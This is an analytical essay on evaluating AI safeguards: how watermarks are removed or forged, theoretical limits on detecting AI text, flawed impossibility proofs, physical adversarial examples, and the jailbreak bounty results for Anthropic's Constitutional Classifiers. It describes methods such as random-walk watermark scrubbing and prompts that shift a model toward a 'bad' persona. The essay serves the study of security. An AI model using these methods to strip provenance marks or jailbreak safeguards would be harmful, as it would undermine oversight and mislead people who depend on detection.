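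Making a watermark harder to remove can therefore make it easier to forge, and vice versa. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* cites work describing this as a fundamental trade-off, in which robust marks are easier to forge. A similar trade-off arises in how the green-list scheme chooses its lists. If the lists depend on only one previous token, someone who collects enough marked text can work out which words usually follow a given word and write new text with the mark. Making the lists depend on more of the preceding words hides the pattern better, but a paraphrase that changes any of those words can then alter the count of green-list words.

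Despite the trade-off, a watermark can be made harder both to remove and to forge. *Enhancing LLM Watermark Resilience Against Both Scrubbing and Spoofing Attacks* (2025) measured removal and forgery separately. Its design had a detection rate on paraphrased texts 6.4 to 24.6 percentage points higher than a version of the green-list scheme, and its detector accepted fewer forgeries than the schemes it was compared with.

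A forger may be able to remove a picture's watermark just by adding another. *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (2026) tested 48 combinations of an existing mark and a new one. Marks that a program had added to a finished picture disappeared when the same program ran again with a different message. Whoever added the last mark can then plausibly claim to have made the picture.

### Which attack counts against which purpose

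The survey calls removal and forgery a "dual threat" to watermarks, but few uses of a watermark face both threats equally.

| Purpose | What counts against it | What counts little |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling output that people don't disguise | Ordinary handling erases the mark, or the text is too short | Deliberate removal |
| Catching people who disguise AI output | Cheap removal that keeps the quality, or easy access to unmarked models | Most forgery |
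| Proving that a text came from the model | Forgery, or false alarms on unmarked text | Removal |

By this test, the crop-and-resize result is a bigger problem for labelling than the more sophisticated MarkNull, because honest people crop pictures every day and don't run MarkNull on them. Word-choice marks do fairly well at labelling. In *QuantileMark* (2026), swapping a fifth of the words for synonyms hardly affected detection in texts of 300 tokens. A marked text still scored higher than an unmarked one 99.6% of the time, though a full paraphrase reduced that to 76%. Kirchenbauer and colleagues accept that a motivated attacker can break their watermark, but note that AI text is mostly undetectable by default unless it is watermarked, in which case people have to make an effort to hide it.

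Removing a watermark from a text doesn't explain how the original came to have one. Tamim and Khan misapply the attack in this way when they imagine a trial in which the prosecution shows that a text carries a watermark. The defence paraphrases the text, the detector no longer finds a mark, and the evidence has "just evaporated". But the paraphrase is a different text, so testing it doesn't change what the detector found in the original.

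The important figure in that trial is how often the detector flags texts the model didn't write, which Tamim and Khan also measured. Their version of SynthID-Text flagged 10 of 184 paraphrased human texts (5.4%) and 6 of 30 marked ones (20%), so a positive result multiplies the odds that a text is marked by only about 3.7. The green-list detector flagged 9 of 30 marked texts and none of 237 human ones. Even if its true false alarm rate were 1.6%, the top of their confidence interval, a positive result would multiply the odds by about 19. A court should prefer the green-list detector, although paraphrasing defeated it every time. Courts also ask whether a method's error rates are known, so the unstable detection rates are a fair objection.

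Even a genuine mark doesn't prove that Claude wrote the text. Anthropic says it can't tell whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it, and that someone may have changed the text afterwards. A student who wrote their own essay and asked Claude for a thorough edit could hand it in with a genuine mark. The possibility of forgery also lets a guilty student claim that somebody else planted the mark.

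The EU's AI Act, as Tamim and Khan quote it, requires marking that is "sufficiently reliable, interoperable, effective and robust as far as this is technically feasible". Removing a watermark therefore doesn't show that a company has broken this rule unless a better mark was feasible. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* gives companies a voluntary way to comply. The law firm PLMJ reports that the code includes a hidden watermark that is difficult to remove, and treats stored records of output only as a supplement. According to the news-industry standards body IPTC (2026), companies that sign must also forbid users from deliberately removing metadata. This ban helps with labelling but does little to stop people who are willing to break the rules.

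California's SB 942 requires disclosure that is "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", which is much closer to what is needed to catch people who try to evade detection. An attack that removes a picture's watermark in half a second is strong evidence that the watermarks it works on don't meet that standard. It is much weaker evidence against the EU's rule, and it has no bearing on whether a watermark the detector finds is genuine. The theorem that strong watermarking is impossible under certain assumptions about the attacker's abilities is also about removal.

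## From a class of safeguards to the goal: impossibility theorems

A proof can show that a permanent watermark is impossible, which no list of broken watermarks can do, because a proof also covers designs that nobody has built yet. But it applies only to safeguards that fit its definitions and attackers with the abilities it assumes. People who repeat an impossibility result often leave out both conditions.

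### Walking away from a watermark

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that nobody can build a strong watermark if attackers have certain abilities. A watermark is strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without making the output significantly worse. A weak watermark only has to survive a stated set of changes, such as edits to a tenth of the words, or at the very least copying and pasting.

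Quality here is a function Q(x, y) that scores output y as a response to prompt x on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacker has to keep this score up but can change the meaning of the output. For example, a student who wants to hand in an essay without a watermark can use any essay that would get the same grade, even if it argues something else.

The theorem assumes that the attacker can tell whether an altered output is still as good as the original. It also assumes that the attacker can make small random changes that each have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and that a series of these changes can lead from any good output to any other.

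The attacker makes a random change, keeps it if the quality hasn't fallen, undoes it otherwise, and repeats. Each kept change is one step in a random walk among the good outputs. After enough steps, the output no longer depends on the original, just as the order of a well-shuffled pack of cards no longer depends on the order it started in. The output doesn't depend on the watermark's secret key either, because the attacker chose every change without knowing the key. The detector will therefore flag the final output no more often than it flags texts that were never watermarked.

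This works because a useful watermark has to be rare among good answers. Otherwise, too many people would be falsely accused of using AI. Suppose a prompt has a billion good answers and the detector wrongly flags one unmarked text in a thousand. On average over possible keys, it will flag about a million of the good answers and pass the rest. A walk that can reach all the good answers will therefore almost certainly end at an unmarked one.

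In the simplest version of the theorem, the attacker succeeds with a probability of about (1 − f)/2, where f is the false positive rate. If f is 10%, the probability is about 45%. The probability is halved because this version guarantees success only when the original output is of at least median quality. With a stronger assumption about the walk, the probability approaches 1 − f.

This is stronger than a proof that every watermark has some attack that removes it, because the same attack works on all of them and the attacker doesn't need to know which scheme the company uses.

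The theorem doesn't establish how long the attack takes on real text. The number of changes the attacker must try is roughly the number of steps the walk needs before its position barely depends on where it started, divided by the chance that a change preserves quality. If the walk needs 500 steps and half of the changes preserve quality, the attacker must try about 1,000 changes. If it needs 50,000 steps and one change in a hundred preserves quality, the attacker must try about five million.

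Zhang and colleagues therefore also tried the attack. They had Llama 2 continue news articles for 200 tokens under three watermarking schemes. A much weaker model then replaced short stretches of the text, a model trained on people's preferences rejected changes that made it worse, and GPT-3.5 did a final check. GPT-4, which took no part in the attack, compared the original and altered texts, giving −1 if it strongly preferred the original and +1 if it strongly preferred the altered text.

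| Scheme | Average detection score before | After | GPT-4's average preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 6.24 | 1.63 | −0.09 |
| Unigram, a variant designed to survive a limited number of edits | 8.21 | 1.46 | −0.08 |
| The design by Kuditipudi and colleagues | 3.54 | 0.75 | −0.07 |

All three averages ended below 1.645, a score that unmarked text exceeds about 5% of the time. GPT-4's preferences cover only texts on which the attack succeeded, so they show how much quality is lost when it succeeds, not how often it succeeds. Unigram is proven to survive a limited number of edits, and the proof still holds because the attack must have exceeded that limit.

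The attack would be pointless if the weaker model could write equally good articles by itself. Zhang and colleagues had it write 40 articles, and GPT-4 strongly preferred the watermarked text every time. The attack also removed two image watermarks with a slight loss of quality, though the model that altered the images was not much weaker than the one that made them.

Longer texts can keep the green-list watermark detectable after a paraphrase, but length did not help against the random walk, because the walk can go on until hardly any of the original word pairs are left.

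The assumptions fail for some prompts. If a question has only one acceptable answer, the attacker can't change it, but the model can't watermark it either, because it has no choice of wording. Zhang and colleagues argue that wherever watermarking is possible, the walk will usually be possible too. That seems right for essays but is less clear for outputs whose parts depend closely on one another. A model asked for a crossword could choose among a vast number of good ones, so it has plenty of room to hide a mark. But an attacker who changed one word would spoil the words that cross it, and might have to rebuild much of the puzzle to reach another good one.

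Zhang and colleagues expect progress in AI to help attackers more than designers, because checking an answer is usually easier than producing one. They also imagine an attacker who adds an arbitrary condition to the prompt, so strict that only one good answer meets it. A model capable enough to find that answer could not watermark it, because it would have no other good answers to choose from. In November 2023, they noted that models could not yet find such answers.

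According to the paper, weak watermarks can still keep AI text out of training data, make cheating less convenient and trace outputs that people pass on unaltered. A company that wants to label ordinary output needs only a weak watermark, so the theorem doesn't prevent it from doing so.

### Detecting AI text without a watermark

Other detectors look for natural differences between AI and human writing. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, prove a limit on how well any such detector can perform, including those not yet invented. The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV) between AI and human text. To find TV, take the probability that an AI text falls in a given set of texts and the probability that a human text does, and choose the set for which these differ most. That difference is TV. It is 0 if every text is equally likely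 to come from either source and 1 if the two sources never produce the same text.

Suppose a detector wrongly flags a share f of human texts. It can flag at most f + TV of AI texts, because otherwise the set of texts it flags would separate the sources by more than TV. Averaging this limit over every f from 0 to 1 gives

AUROC ≤ ∫₀¹ min(f + TV, 1) df = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

AUROC is the probability that the detector scores a random AI text higher than a random human text, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. If the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of AI and human text is 0.2, AUROC can be at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68.

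If half of the essays are human-written and half are AI-written, a detector's lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − TV), where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of human and AI essays. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) explains this formula in detail. When TV is 0.2, the lowest error rate is 40%, only a little better than a coin toss. A teacher might care more about false accusations than about this average. At the same TV, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human essays can catch at most 21% of AI essays.

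The theorem holds for any two sources, such as a particular person and a model trained to imitate that person. TV might be very small for such a pair, but the theorem doesn't give the TV for any real model, so it can't by itself show that detection fails.

The theorem also doesn't rule out watermarks, which work by making AI text different from human text. The green-list detector caught 98.4% of watermarked passages with almost no false alarms, so for someone with the key, the total variation distance between watermarked and human text must be at least 0.98. Paraphrasing the text with an unwatermarked model can reduce that distance again.

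Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) reply in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that detection is nearly always possible with enough samples. They give the example of a social media account that may belong to a bot. An investigator can read hundreds of its posts and combine the evidence from small differences between them and human writing.

Suppose an AI uses a certain turn of phrase in 60% of its posts, people use it in 40% of theirs, and the posts don't otherwise differ. TV for one post is 0.2. The best detector has an AUROC of 0.60, below the theorem's upper bound of 0.68, which detectors can't reach for some pairs of sources. With 25 posts, an investigator who checks whether more than half contain the phrase will be wrong about 15% of the time. With 100 posts, the error rate falls to about 2%, and AUROC rises to about 0.998.

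Chakraborty and colleagues estimate that the number of samples needed grows in proportion to 1/TV². If the phrase appears in 51% of the AI's posts and 49% of people's, TV is 0.02, a tenth of what it was, and the investigator needs about 10,000 posts instead of 100 for the same accuracy.

This is consistent with the first theorem, which also applies to bundles of posts. TV is much larger for a bundle of 100 posts than for a single post, so the ceiling on AUROC is higher. For any fixed number of posts, an AI could write so much like a person that detection fails, but once the difference between their writing is fixed, however small, some number of posts is enough to detect it.

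Which result matters more depends on how much text is available. A platform may have thousands of posts from an account, while a teacher may have one essay. The simple calculation also assumes that the posts are independent and all come from the same source. A hundred posts contain much less evidence than it suggests if the account's owner wrote half of them and an AI wrote the rest, or if they all repeat the same few sentences. *Who Wrote This?* likewise cautions that although a longer text may contain more evidence, the formula for the lowest possible error doesn't guarantee that the error approaches zero.

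### How much damage a coded mark can survive

Zhang and colleagues' theorem gives no figure for how much damage erases a watermark. Francati and colleagues prove one for watermarks that work as codes, without assuming that the attacker can judge quality. They treat the mark as a string of symbols from an alphabet of size q. The detector must almost never find a mark in a string that someone chose without the key, and it must still recognise a marked string after damage. They prove that no detector can do both if random damage may change more than a share

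1 − 1/q

of the symbols. For a string of bits, q is 2 and the limit is half.

To see why, suppose an attacker replaces every symbol with a random one. Each new symbol has a 1/q chance of matching the old one, so a fraction of about 1 − 1/q of the symbols changes. The resulting string is random and independent of the original. The detector would have to classify it as both unmarked, because it is random, and marked, because it is a damaged codeword.

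Even a detector allowed to wrongly flag up to half of all random strings must miss nearly half of the marked strings with this much damage.

The limit concerns random damage. It doesn't apply to an attacker who flips every bit, since the detector can flip them back.

Francati and colleagues also show that a code can survive any rate of random damage below half. In their construction, the secret key is a random string that also serves as the mark, and the detector counts the places where another string differs from it. If the key is 16,384 bits long, an unrelated string will differ in about 8,192 places, with a standard deviation of 64. A detector that accepts up to 7,800 differences tolerates damage to 47.6% of the bits and flags an unrelated string less than once in a billion times. With longer strings, the designer can get as close to half as they like. The construction shows that the limit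 is exact, but Francati and colleagues don't propose it as a practical watermark.

How much the limit matters in practice depends on what the damage does to the output. For text with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the limit is 99.998%, which means replacing essentially the whole text with random words, and no reader would accept the result. The limit is more worrying for pictures, because an attacker may be able to scramble the hidden signal without visibly changing the picture.

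Francati and colleagues present their crop-and-resize attack as evidence that this happens. They acknowledge that cropping isn't the random damage in the theorem, and the difference matters. The attack flipped 48.07% of the 16,384 hidden signs in the one picture for which they give an exact figure. That is 7,876 differences, almost five standard deviations fewer than expected for an unrelated picture. A detector that had kept the exact pattern for that picture could still have recognised it.

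A detector might also be able to reverse much of the damage. Cropping a picture and filling the gap with black, instead of stretching the picture, flipped only about 17% of the signs. Shrinking and re-enlarging a picture flipped about 12%. Most of the damage from crop-and-resize therefore seems to come from moving everything slightly out of position. A detector could try likely crops and move the picture back before reading the signs, whereas nobody can undo random replacement. The existing detector could no longer find the mark after the attack, but the theorem doesn't imply that a better detector would fail too.

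### Mistakes close to every picture

Some theorems suggest that adversarial examples are inevitable. A typical argument uses a result from geometry, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Suppose each of an input's values varies independently along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If a classifier is wrong on a share p of inputs, then the share of all inputs that lie within a distance r of a mistake, measured in the L2 norm, is at least

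Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r).

Φ and Φ⁻¹ convert between shares and positions on the bell curve, as they do in the guarantee for randomised smoothing.

If a classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs with 3,072 values each, as many as a CIFAR-10 picture has, then at least half of all inputs are within 2.33 of a misclassified input, and at least 99% are within 4.65. A typical input is about 55 from the centre, so a change of 4.65 is fairly small. Better accuracy increases these distances only slowly. If the classifier is wrong on one input in a million, half of all inputs are still within 4.75 of a misclassified input.

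This happens because a space with thousands of dimensions has so many directions to move in that even a small region of mistakes is close to almost every other point.

But real pictures don't vary like this. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, and pictures of trucks and airplanes may form separate clusters with wide gaps between them. A classifier's boundaries could then lie in the gaps, making it both accurate and robust. Human vision gives some reason to think such a classifier is possible. If the assumption held for natural pictures, people would also misclassify slightly altered versions of most pictures they see, but they rarely seem to when the alterations are this small.

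Even where the theorem applies, it gives a size of change at which mistakes become common. It doesn't imply that a classifier must fail against an attacker limited to much smaller changes. A designer who wants to classify 90% of pictures correctly under such a limit may succeed even if every classifier has some adversarial examples.

### The NIST proof about guardrails

In 2026, CybersecAsia reported that NIST "argues robustness is mathematically impossible". Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) made a similar claim. Both refer to *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2026), an article by one NIST scientist, Apostol Vassilev, published in IEEE Security & Privacy in May. Vassilev was also the lead author of NIST's taxonomy of attacks.

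In NIST's announcement that June, Vassilev makes a narrower claim, that no finite set of guardrails is "universally robust against adversarial prompts". He adds that defenders can still make attacks prohibitively expensive if they keep searching for new ones, update their guardrails and prepare to recover quickly. By NIST's account, then, the proof leaves open a safeguard that few attackers can afford to break, though it rules out a fixed one that works forever against every attack.

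The proof doesn't establish even the narrower claim. The preprint of *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) gives the proof in full. It adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, published by Gregory Chaitin in 1974, about the shortest program that can print a given text. A short program can print the letter "a" a million times, but a program that prints a million random letters usually has to contain more or less the whole text.

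Chaitin's theorem is that a fixed proof checker can never confirm that any particular text needs a program longer than n, once n is large enough. If it could, a program shorter than n could search through every text and every possible proof until the checker confirmed such a case, then print that text. But the text was confirmed to need a program longer than n, which is a contradiction.

Vassilev applies this to the prompts that a company's policy blocks. There are infinitely many such prompts, because a user can always make a blocked prompt longer by adding harmless words. Printing some of them takes a program longer than n, and the checker can't confirm this. He concludes from this that no policy will stop every adversarial prompt.

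That conclusion doesn't follow. The checker can't confirm a certain fact about the length of a program that prints the prompt, but that fact has nothing to do with whether the prompt is harmful or whether the guardrails let it through. In the proof, the prompt even comes from the set that the policy already blocks.

Suppose a chatbot accepts only 100 approved, harmless questions and rejects everything else. Vassilev's theorem applies to it because it blocks infinitely many prompts, so its checker can't confirm some facts about how compressible those prompts are. But no harmful prompt will get past the checker. This chatbot isn't very useful, but the proof doesn't require it to be.

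A second theorem covers real systems, which limit prompt length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so if the policy settles every case, a perfect filter exists in principle, as a table with the right decision for each prompt. Nobody could build it, and Vassilev is right that no organisation could test every prompt that fits in a modern model. But that difficulty comes from the number of prompts, not from Gödel's theorem. In one case of the second proof, Vassilev also counts the checker's failure to confirm a false statement as a limitation, although a checker shouldn't confirm false statements.

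It may still be true that every useful chatbot can be jailbroken. The twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke are better evidence for that than this proof is. The flaw in the proof is also no reason to believe that a perfect set of guardrails exists.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) draws a more limited conclusion from related mathematics. For any fixed verifier that never approves a violation, some behaviour complies with the policy but is too complex for the verifier to certify. This limits the recognition of safe behaviour, so a company that allowed only what it could certify would lose some useful behaviour but wouldn't let a violation through. Developers also need a proof only for their own system, so they can choose to build one that is easy to verify, as seL4's developers did.

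### Theorems about aligning and filtering language models

Vassilev criticises earlier impossibility results for relying on strong assumptions, and considers his own result stronger because it assumes only that AI systems compute. But a theorem with so few assumptions has little connection to jailbreaks. We can learn more about language models from results that assume more about them, provided the assumptions are realistic.

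*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, a 2023 paper by Wolf and colleagues, treats a language model as a mixture of components that behave differently, and assumes that their outputs are distinguishable. This could make alignment fragile. Suppose a model behaves like a mixture of 99.9% a well-behaved writer and 0.1% a badly behaved one, and continues a text in the manner of whichever writer seems more likely to have produced it so far. If each sentence of a prompt is twice as likely to come from the bad writer as from the good one, each sentence doubles the odds in favour of the bad writer. After ten sentences, those odds have risen from 1 to 999 to about even, and after twenty they are about 1,000 to 1.

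On these assumptions, training that makes bad behaviour rare only lengthens the prompt needed to elicit it. If training reduced the bad writer's share to one in a million, twenty sentences would bring the odds to even. To prevent this, training would have to remove the bad component completely or make it impossible to separate from the rest with a prompt.

A real model may not behave like the fixed mixture the calculation assumes, and safety training may teach it to respond to a suspicious prompt by becoming more careful. The company can also limit the length of prompts or put a separate filter in front of the model, in which case the result would apply to the model but not to the whole system. Vassilev reports that Wolf and colleagues themselves want a theory with more realistic assumptions.

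Filters also have theoretical limits. In 2023, Glukhov and colleagues studied the limits of censoring language models, and according to Vassilev, they accept that the practical consequences are hard to assess except case by case. One difficulty is that a capable model may be able to interpret a request in a form that a simpler filter can't, so such a filter can't judge every request by its meaning. The company can still set the filter to reject whatever it can't interpret. Some honest users will then be refused, so the practical effect of the limit depends on how many refusals the company will accept.

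### When a proof is about something else

Cryptographers have long seen people make the opposite mistake and trust a system too much because it has a security proof. In 2002, Mihir Bellare and colleagues proved that the encryption in SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, was secure. In 2009, Martin Albrecht, Kenny Paterson and Gaven Watson showed that it wasn't, using an attack that relied on the encrypted field giving each message's length. The mathematical model of the protocol had left this field out.

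The definition of the attacker can become outdated. Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder's protocols from the 1970s assumed that all participants would follow the rules. By the 1990s, researchers were also considering dishonest insiders, and neither protocol was secure against them. A proof may also cover only one kind of attack. Lars Knudsen helped design a cipher that was proven to resist differential cryptanalysis, and later found an easy way to break it with a different kind of attack.

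In other cases, the proof itself is wrong. In 1994, Bellare and Phillip Rogaway published a security proof for OAEP, a method of preparing messages for encryption, and it came into wide use. Victor Shoup showed in 2001 that the proof had a gap that nobody could repair. But OAEP turned out to be probably safe when combined with RSA, a widely used encryption system, so a broken security proof doesn't show that a system is insecure.

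Impossibility results can mislead in the same ways. Applying the limit on random damage directly to a cropped picture means relying on a model that leaves something out, as the SSH proof did. Vassilev's argument has a gap, like the OAEP proof, but its conclusion may still be true.

A proof of security is more convincing if it assumes a very capable attacker, because a system that resists one will also resist weaker attackers. By the same reasoning, a proof of impossibility should assume a very capable defender. Zhang and colleagues mostly do this. They let the designer keep the key secret, modify the model's internals and show the detector the original prompt, while the attacker can be computationally weaker than the model and see only its outputs. But their definition of success is demanding, because a strong watermark has to resist every realistic attacker who preserves quality. Their theorem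 doesn't rule out easier goals, such as a school's goal of making cheating take longer than writing the essay.

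## What follows when an attack fails

An attack can fail because the safeguard is strong or because the attack was weak. By Herley's asymmetry, no number of failures can prove that a safeguard is secure. Failures are still evidence of strength if the attackers would probably have got through a weak safeguard. For example, a child's failure to open a safe in five minutes tells us nothing about the safe, but it's probably a good one if a professional burglar can't open it in a week.

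### The stop signs that seemed safe

In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues suggested in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that adversarial examples might pose little threat to self-driving cars. Other researchers had fooled a classifier with close-up photographs of printed, altered pictures. But a moving car's camera captures a sign from many distances and angles, and Lu and colleagues expected this variation to make the attack fail.

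Researchers altered pictures of 100 stop signs with three existing methods, printed them on A4 paper and photographed them from two distances. From half a metre, a detector, which is a program that finds and labels objects in a scene, recognised 65% of the unaltered signs but only 29% of those altered by the most effective method. From 1.5 metres, it recognised 28% of the unaltered signs and 27% of the altered ones, so the alteration made little difference. The researchers also attached larger printed signs to a real stop sign, which was bigger still, and drove towards them with a camera on the windscreen. In one run, the detector mistook an altered sign for a sports ball in two frames but recognised it in all the others, so a car that relied on the majority of frames would have stopped.

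These measurements may well be right, but all three methods calculate an alteration for one fixed view, so none was designed to survive a change of distance. Lu and colleagues also admit that their attack on the detector was not ideal, because much of the effort went into outputs unrelated to the stop sign. They showed that three existing attacks fail when the camera moves, but their title generalised this to every attack. They were more careful in the text, where they referred to "current constructions" and asked whether anyone could build examples that work under most viewing conditions.

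OpenAI had an answer within five days, as Quartz reported. An ordinary adversarial picture of a cat stopped working when enlarged by 0.2%, but Athalye (2017), in *Robust adversarial inputs*, presented one that kept fooling a classifier at many sizes and angles. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, then extended the method to solid objects. Instead of optimising the alteration for one view, the attacker optimises it for the average of many:

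maximise E over t of [ log P(y | t(x′)) − λ × D(t(x′), t(x)) ].

Here x is the original object, x′ is the altered one, and t is a random choice of distance, angle, lighting and similar conditions. P is the probability that the classifier assigns to the wrong label y. D measures how different the two objects look, and λ sets how heavily visible differences count against the attacker. The team 3D-printed an altered turtle and an altered baseball and photographed each from different viewpoints. The classifier labelled the turtle as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and correctly in only 2. It labelled the baseball as espresso in 59 of 100 and correctly in 10. It reliably gave the correct label to unaltered copies of both objects.

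This refuted the belief that a changing viewpoint is enough to defeat adversarial examples, but it didn't show that anyone could fool a car. The turtle fooled a classifier, which only has to label a picture, while a car's detector must also find the object. That October, in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) tested two detectors on another team's altered stop signs, which had fooled a classifier on closely cropped pictures. Both detectors recognised the altered signs about as well as real ones. This time, they included "currently" in the title and stated outright that detectors might not be immune.

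By December, three of the same four researchers had fooled a detector. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, made three patterns that worked reliably when added to videos digitally. Only one made a clear difference when printed and fixed to a real sign. The detector recognised the sign with that pattern in 78 of 209 images (37%) and an ordinary sign nearby in 151 of 205 (74%). The pattern was also large and obvious. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) then reported posters and stickers that made a detector miss a stop sign at varying distances and angles.

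Seeing a sign from many positions does protect a car to some extent. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published sign-hiding attacks against four commercial car models. Of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, 28 had no effect and two worked every time. The researchers found that commercial systems commonly keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. An attack meant to hide a sign therefore has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign. An attack that works 95% of the time at each of 20 independent moments would hide the sign for the whole approach only 36% of the time (0.95^20). The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a fake sign, because one detection is enough. An attack that works 10% of the time at each of the same 20 moments would succeed at least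 once in 88% of approaches.

The 28 failures don't show that the cars are secure, either. The researchers made the patterns on public models and tried them unchanged on the cars, so the attacks were again not designed for the system under test.

### A quiet two months and a public demonstration

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a much harder test, in which attackers could adapt to the safeguard. The system has one filter for requests and another for answers, both trained on examples that Anthropic's model Claude generated from a "constitution", a set of principles that allows recipes for mustard, for instance, but not for mustard gas. Anthropic then offered outsiders up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, but none of them found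 one.

The human testers attacked a prototype that refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of computing power. Anthropic then built a more practical version and tested it on 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts. These succeeded 4.4% of the time, compared with 86% without the classifiers. But the list of prompts was fixed, and the testers had spent their 3,000 hours on the prototype.

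In February 2025, Anthropic let the public spend a week trying to get a guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case.

Anthropic points out that the demonstration made the attackers' task easier in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have updated them and investigated suspicious accounts. The demonstration shows that a universal jailbreak existed, which nobody could have known on the fifth day, but because of these advantages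 it doesn't show how quickly a criminal would succeed.

### What the successor's figures measure

Anthropic's next system was harder to break and took much less compute to run. The old output filter checked answers without the requests, so it could miss an answer in coded language that only the request explained. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced it with a filter that checks both together, then reduced the compute needed in two steps. In the final version, a small check of the model's internal values runs on every conversation and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier.

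The researchers counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to at least six of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Refusals in ordinary use | Added computing (old system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old design, separate filters | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100 |
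| One filter for whole exchanges | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The discovery rate estimates how often an attempt by these participants led to a serious break. It adjusts for the different number of attempts on each system, but the final version's rate is based on a single discovery. At the old system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 discoveries on average, and there would be one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The final version is probably stronger, but this comparison doesn't establish that. The 13 discoveries in the old system show that participants in this programme could find such attacks when they existed, so their finding only one in the final version is better evidence of its strength than a failure by people with no record of success.

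The minimum discovery time estimates how soon the fastest attacker succeeds. For the final version, the fastest participant reported taking 30 hours, the longest minimum for any of the four systems. This measure depends heavily on how many people take part. If each person has a constant chance of success, averaging one break per 300 hours, the first success against the same safeguard would take about 30 hours on average with ten people and about 3 hours with a hundred.

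A filter that blocked everything would pass any attack test, so the refusal rate also matters, as does the amount of computing the filter needs. The final version flagged 0.05% of requests in ordinary traffic over a month in which it ran alongside the live service. That is an average across all users, and the rate is probably much higher for biologists than for people asking about recipes. The final version needs about a fortieth of the computing used by the single filter for whole exchanges.

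In an estimated 1,736 hours, nobody in the programme found a universal jailbreak for the final version, meaning one that got answers to all eight questions at half the unguarded model's detail. Results within the programme were similar for the two-stage version, but Cunningham and colleagues disclose that experts outside it did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. Those experts were more skilled than the programme's participants, who had missed such jailbreaks in more than half a million attempts. Attacks on such safeguards have since become faster. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the UK AI Security Institute had broken both OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Fable 5 within hours.

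### The rule of three

Statisticians have a simple rule for a test with no successes. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. The highest value of p that would still produce such a run at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

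p ≈ 3/n.

If 300 attempts all fail, we can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. For the 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's final version, the upper bound on the success rate for universal jailbreaks is about one in 66,000.

Even if we accept the rule's assumptions, this is less reassuring than it sounds. Participants made about 114 attempts an hour, so 66,000 attempts would take about 580 hours, or less than 15 weeks of full-time work for one person. The same calculation for the 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak in 2025 gives a rate of at most one per 1,000 hours. At that rate, the 3,700 hours of the public demonstration, which produced one universal jailbreak, could have produced up to three or four. Under the rule, then, two months without a universal jailbreak did not show that the system was unbreakable.

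The assumptions also fail because attackers learn. If someone tries the 10,000 combinations of a four-digit lock without repeating any, and the first 9,990 fail, the rule puts the chance that the next one will work below 0.03%. The real chance is 10%, because only ten combinations are left. People who attack a chatbot have no complete list to work through, but they also drop what failed, and they build on what nearly worked, so their past failures can make the next attempt more likely to succeed.

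The demonstration shows signs that attackers learned over time. All four successful participants finished in the last two of the seven days, which would happen only about 0.7% of the time ((2/7)^4) if success were equally likely on each day. Another possible explanation is that the cash prizes Anthropic announced on the third day attracted better attackers. In either case, the results of the first five days were a poor predictor of the results of the last two.

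Many attempts are also near-copies of one another. At 114 an hour, people can't have devised each one separately. A thousand variations on a bad idea provide little more evidence than one, so it makes more sense to count people than attempts. If none of 183 people succeeds, the rule suggests that fewer than about 1.6% of similar people would succeed with similar effort. In the demonstration, 4 of 339 people (1.2%) answered all eight questions and 1 (0.3%) had a clearly universal method. But the 1.6% bound also applies only to people like those in the test, not to a team of specialists.

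Finally, the rule treats each success as a separate event, but a jailbreak can be reused. Once somebody finds one, their next attempt will probably work too, and so will other people's if the finder shares it. We therefore can't use the rate of discovery before that point to predict how much harm will follow.

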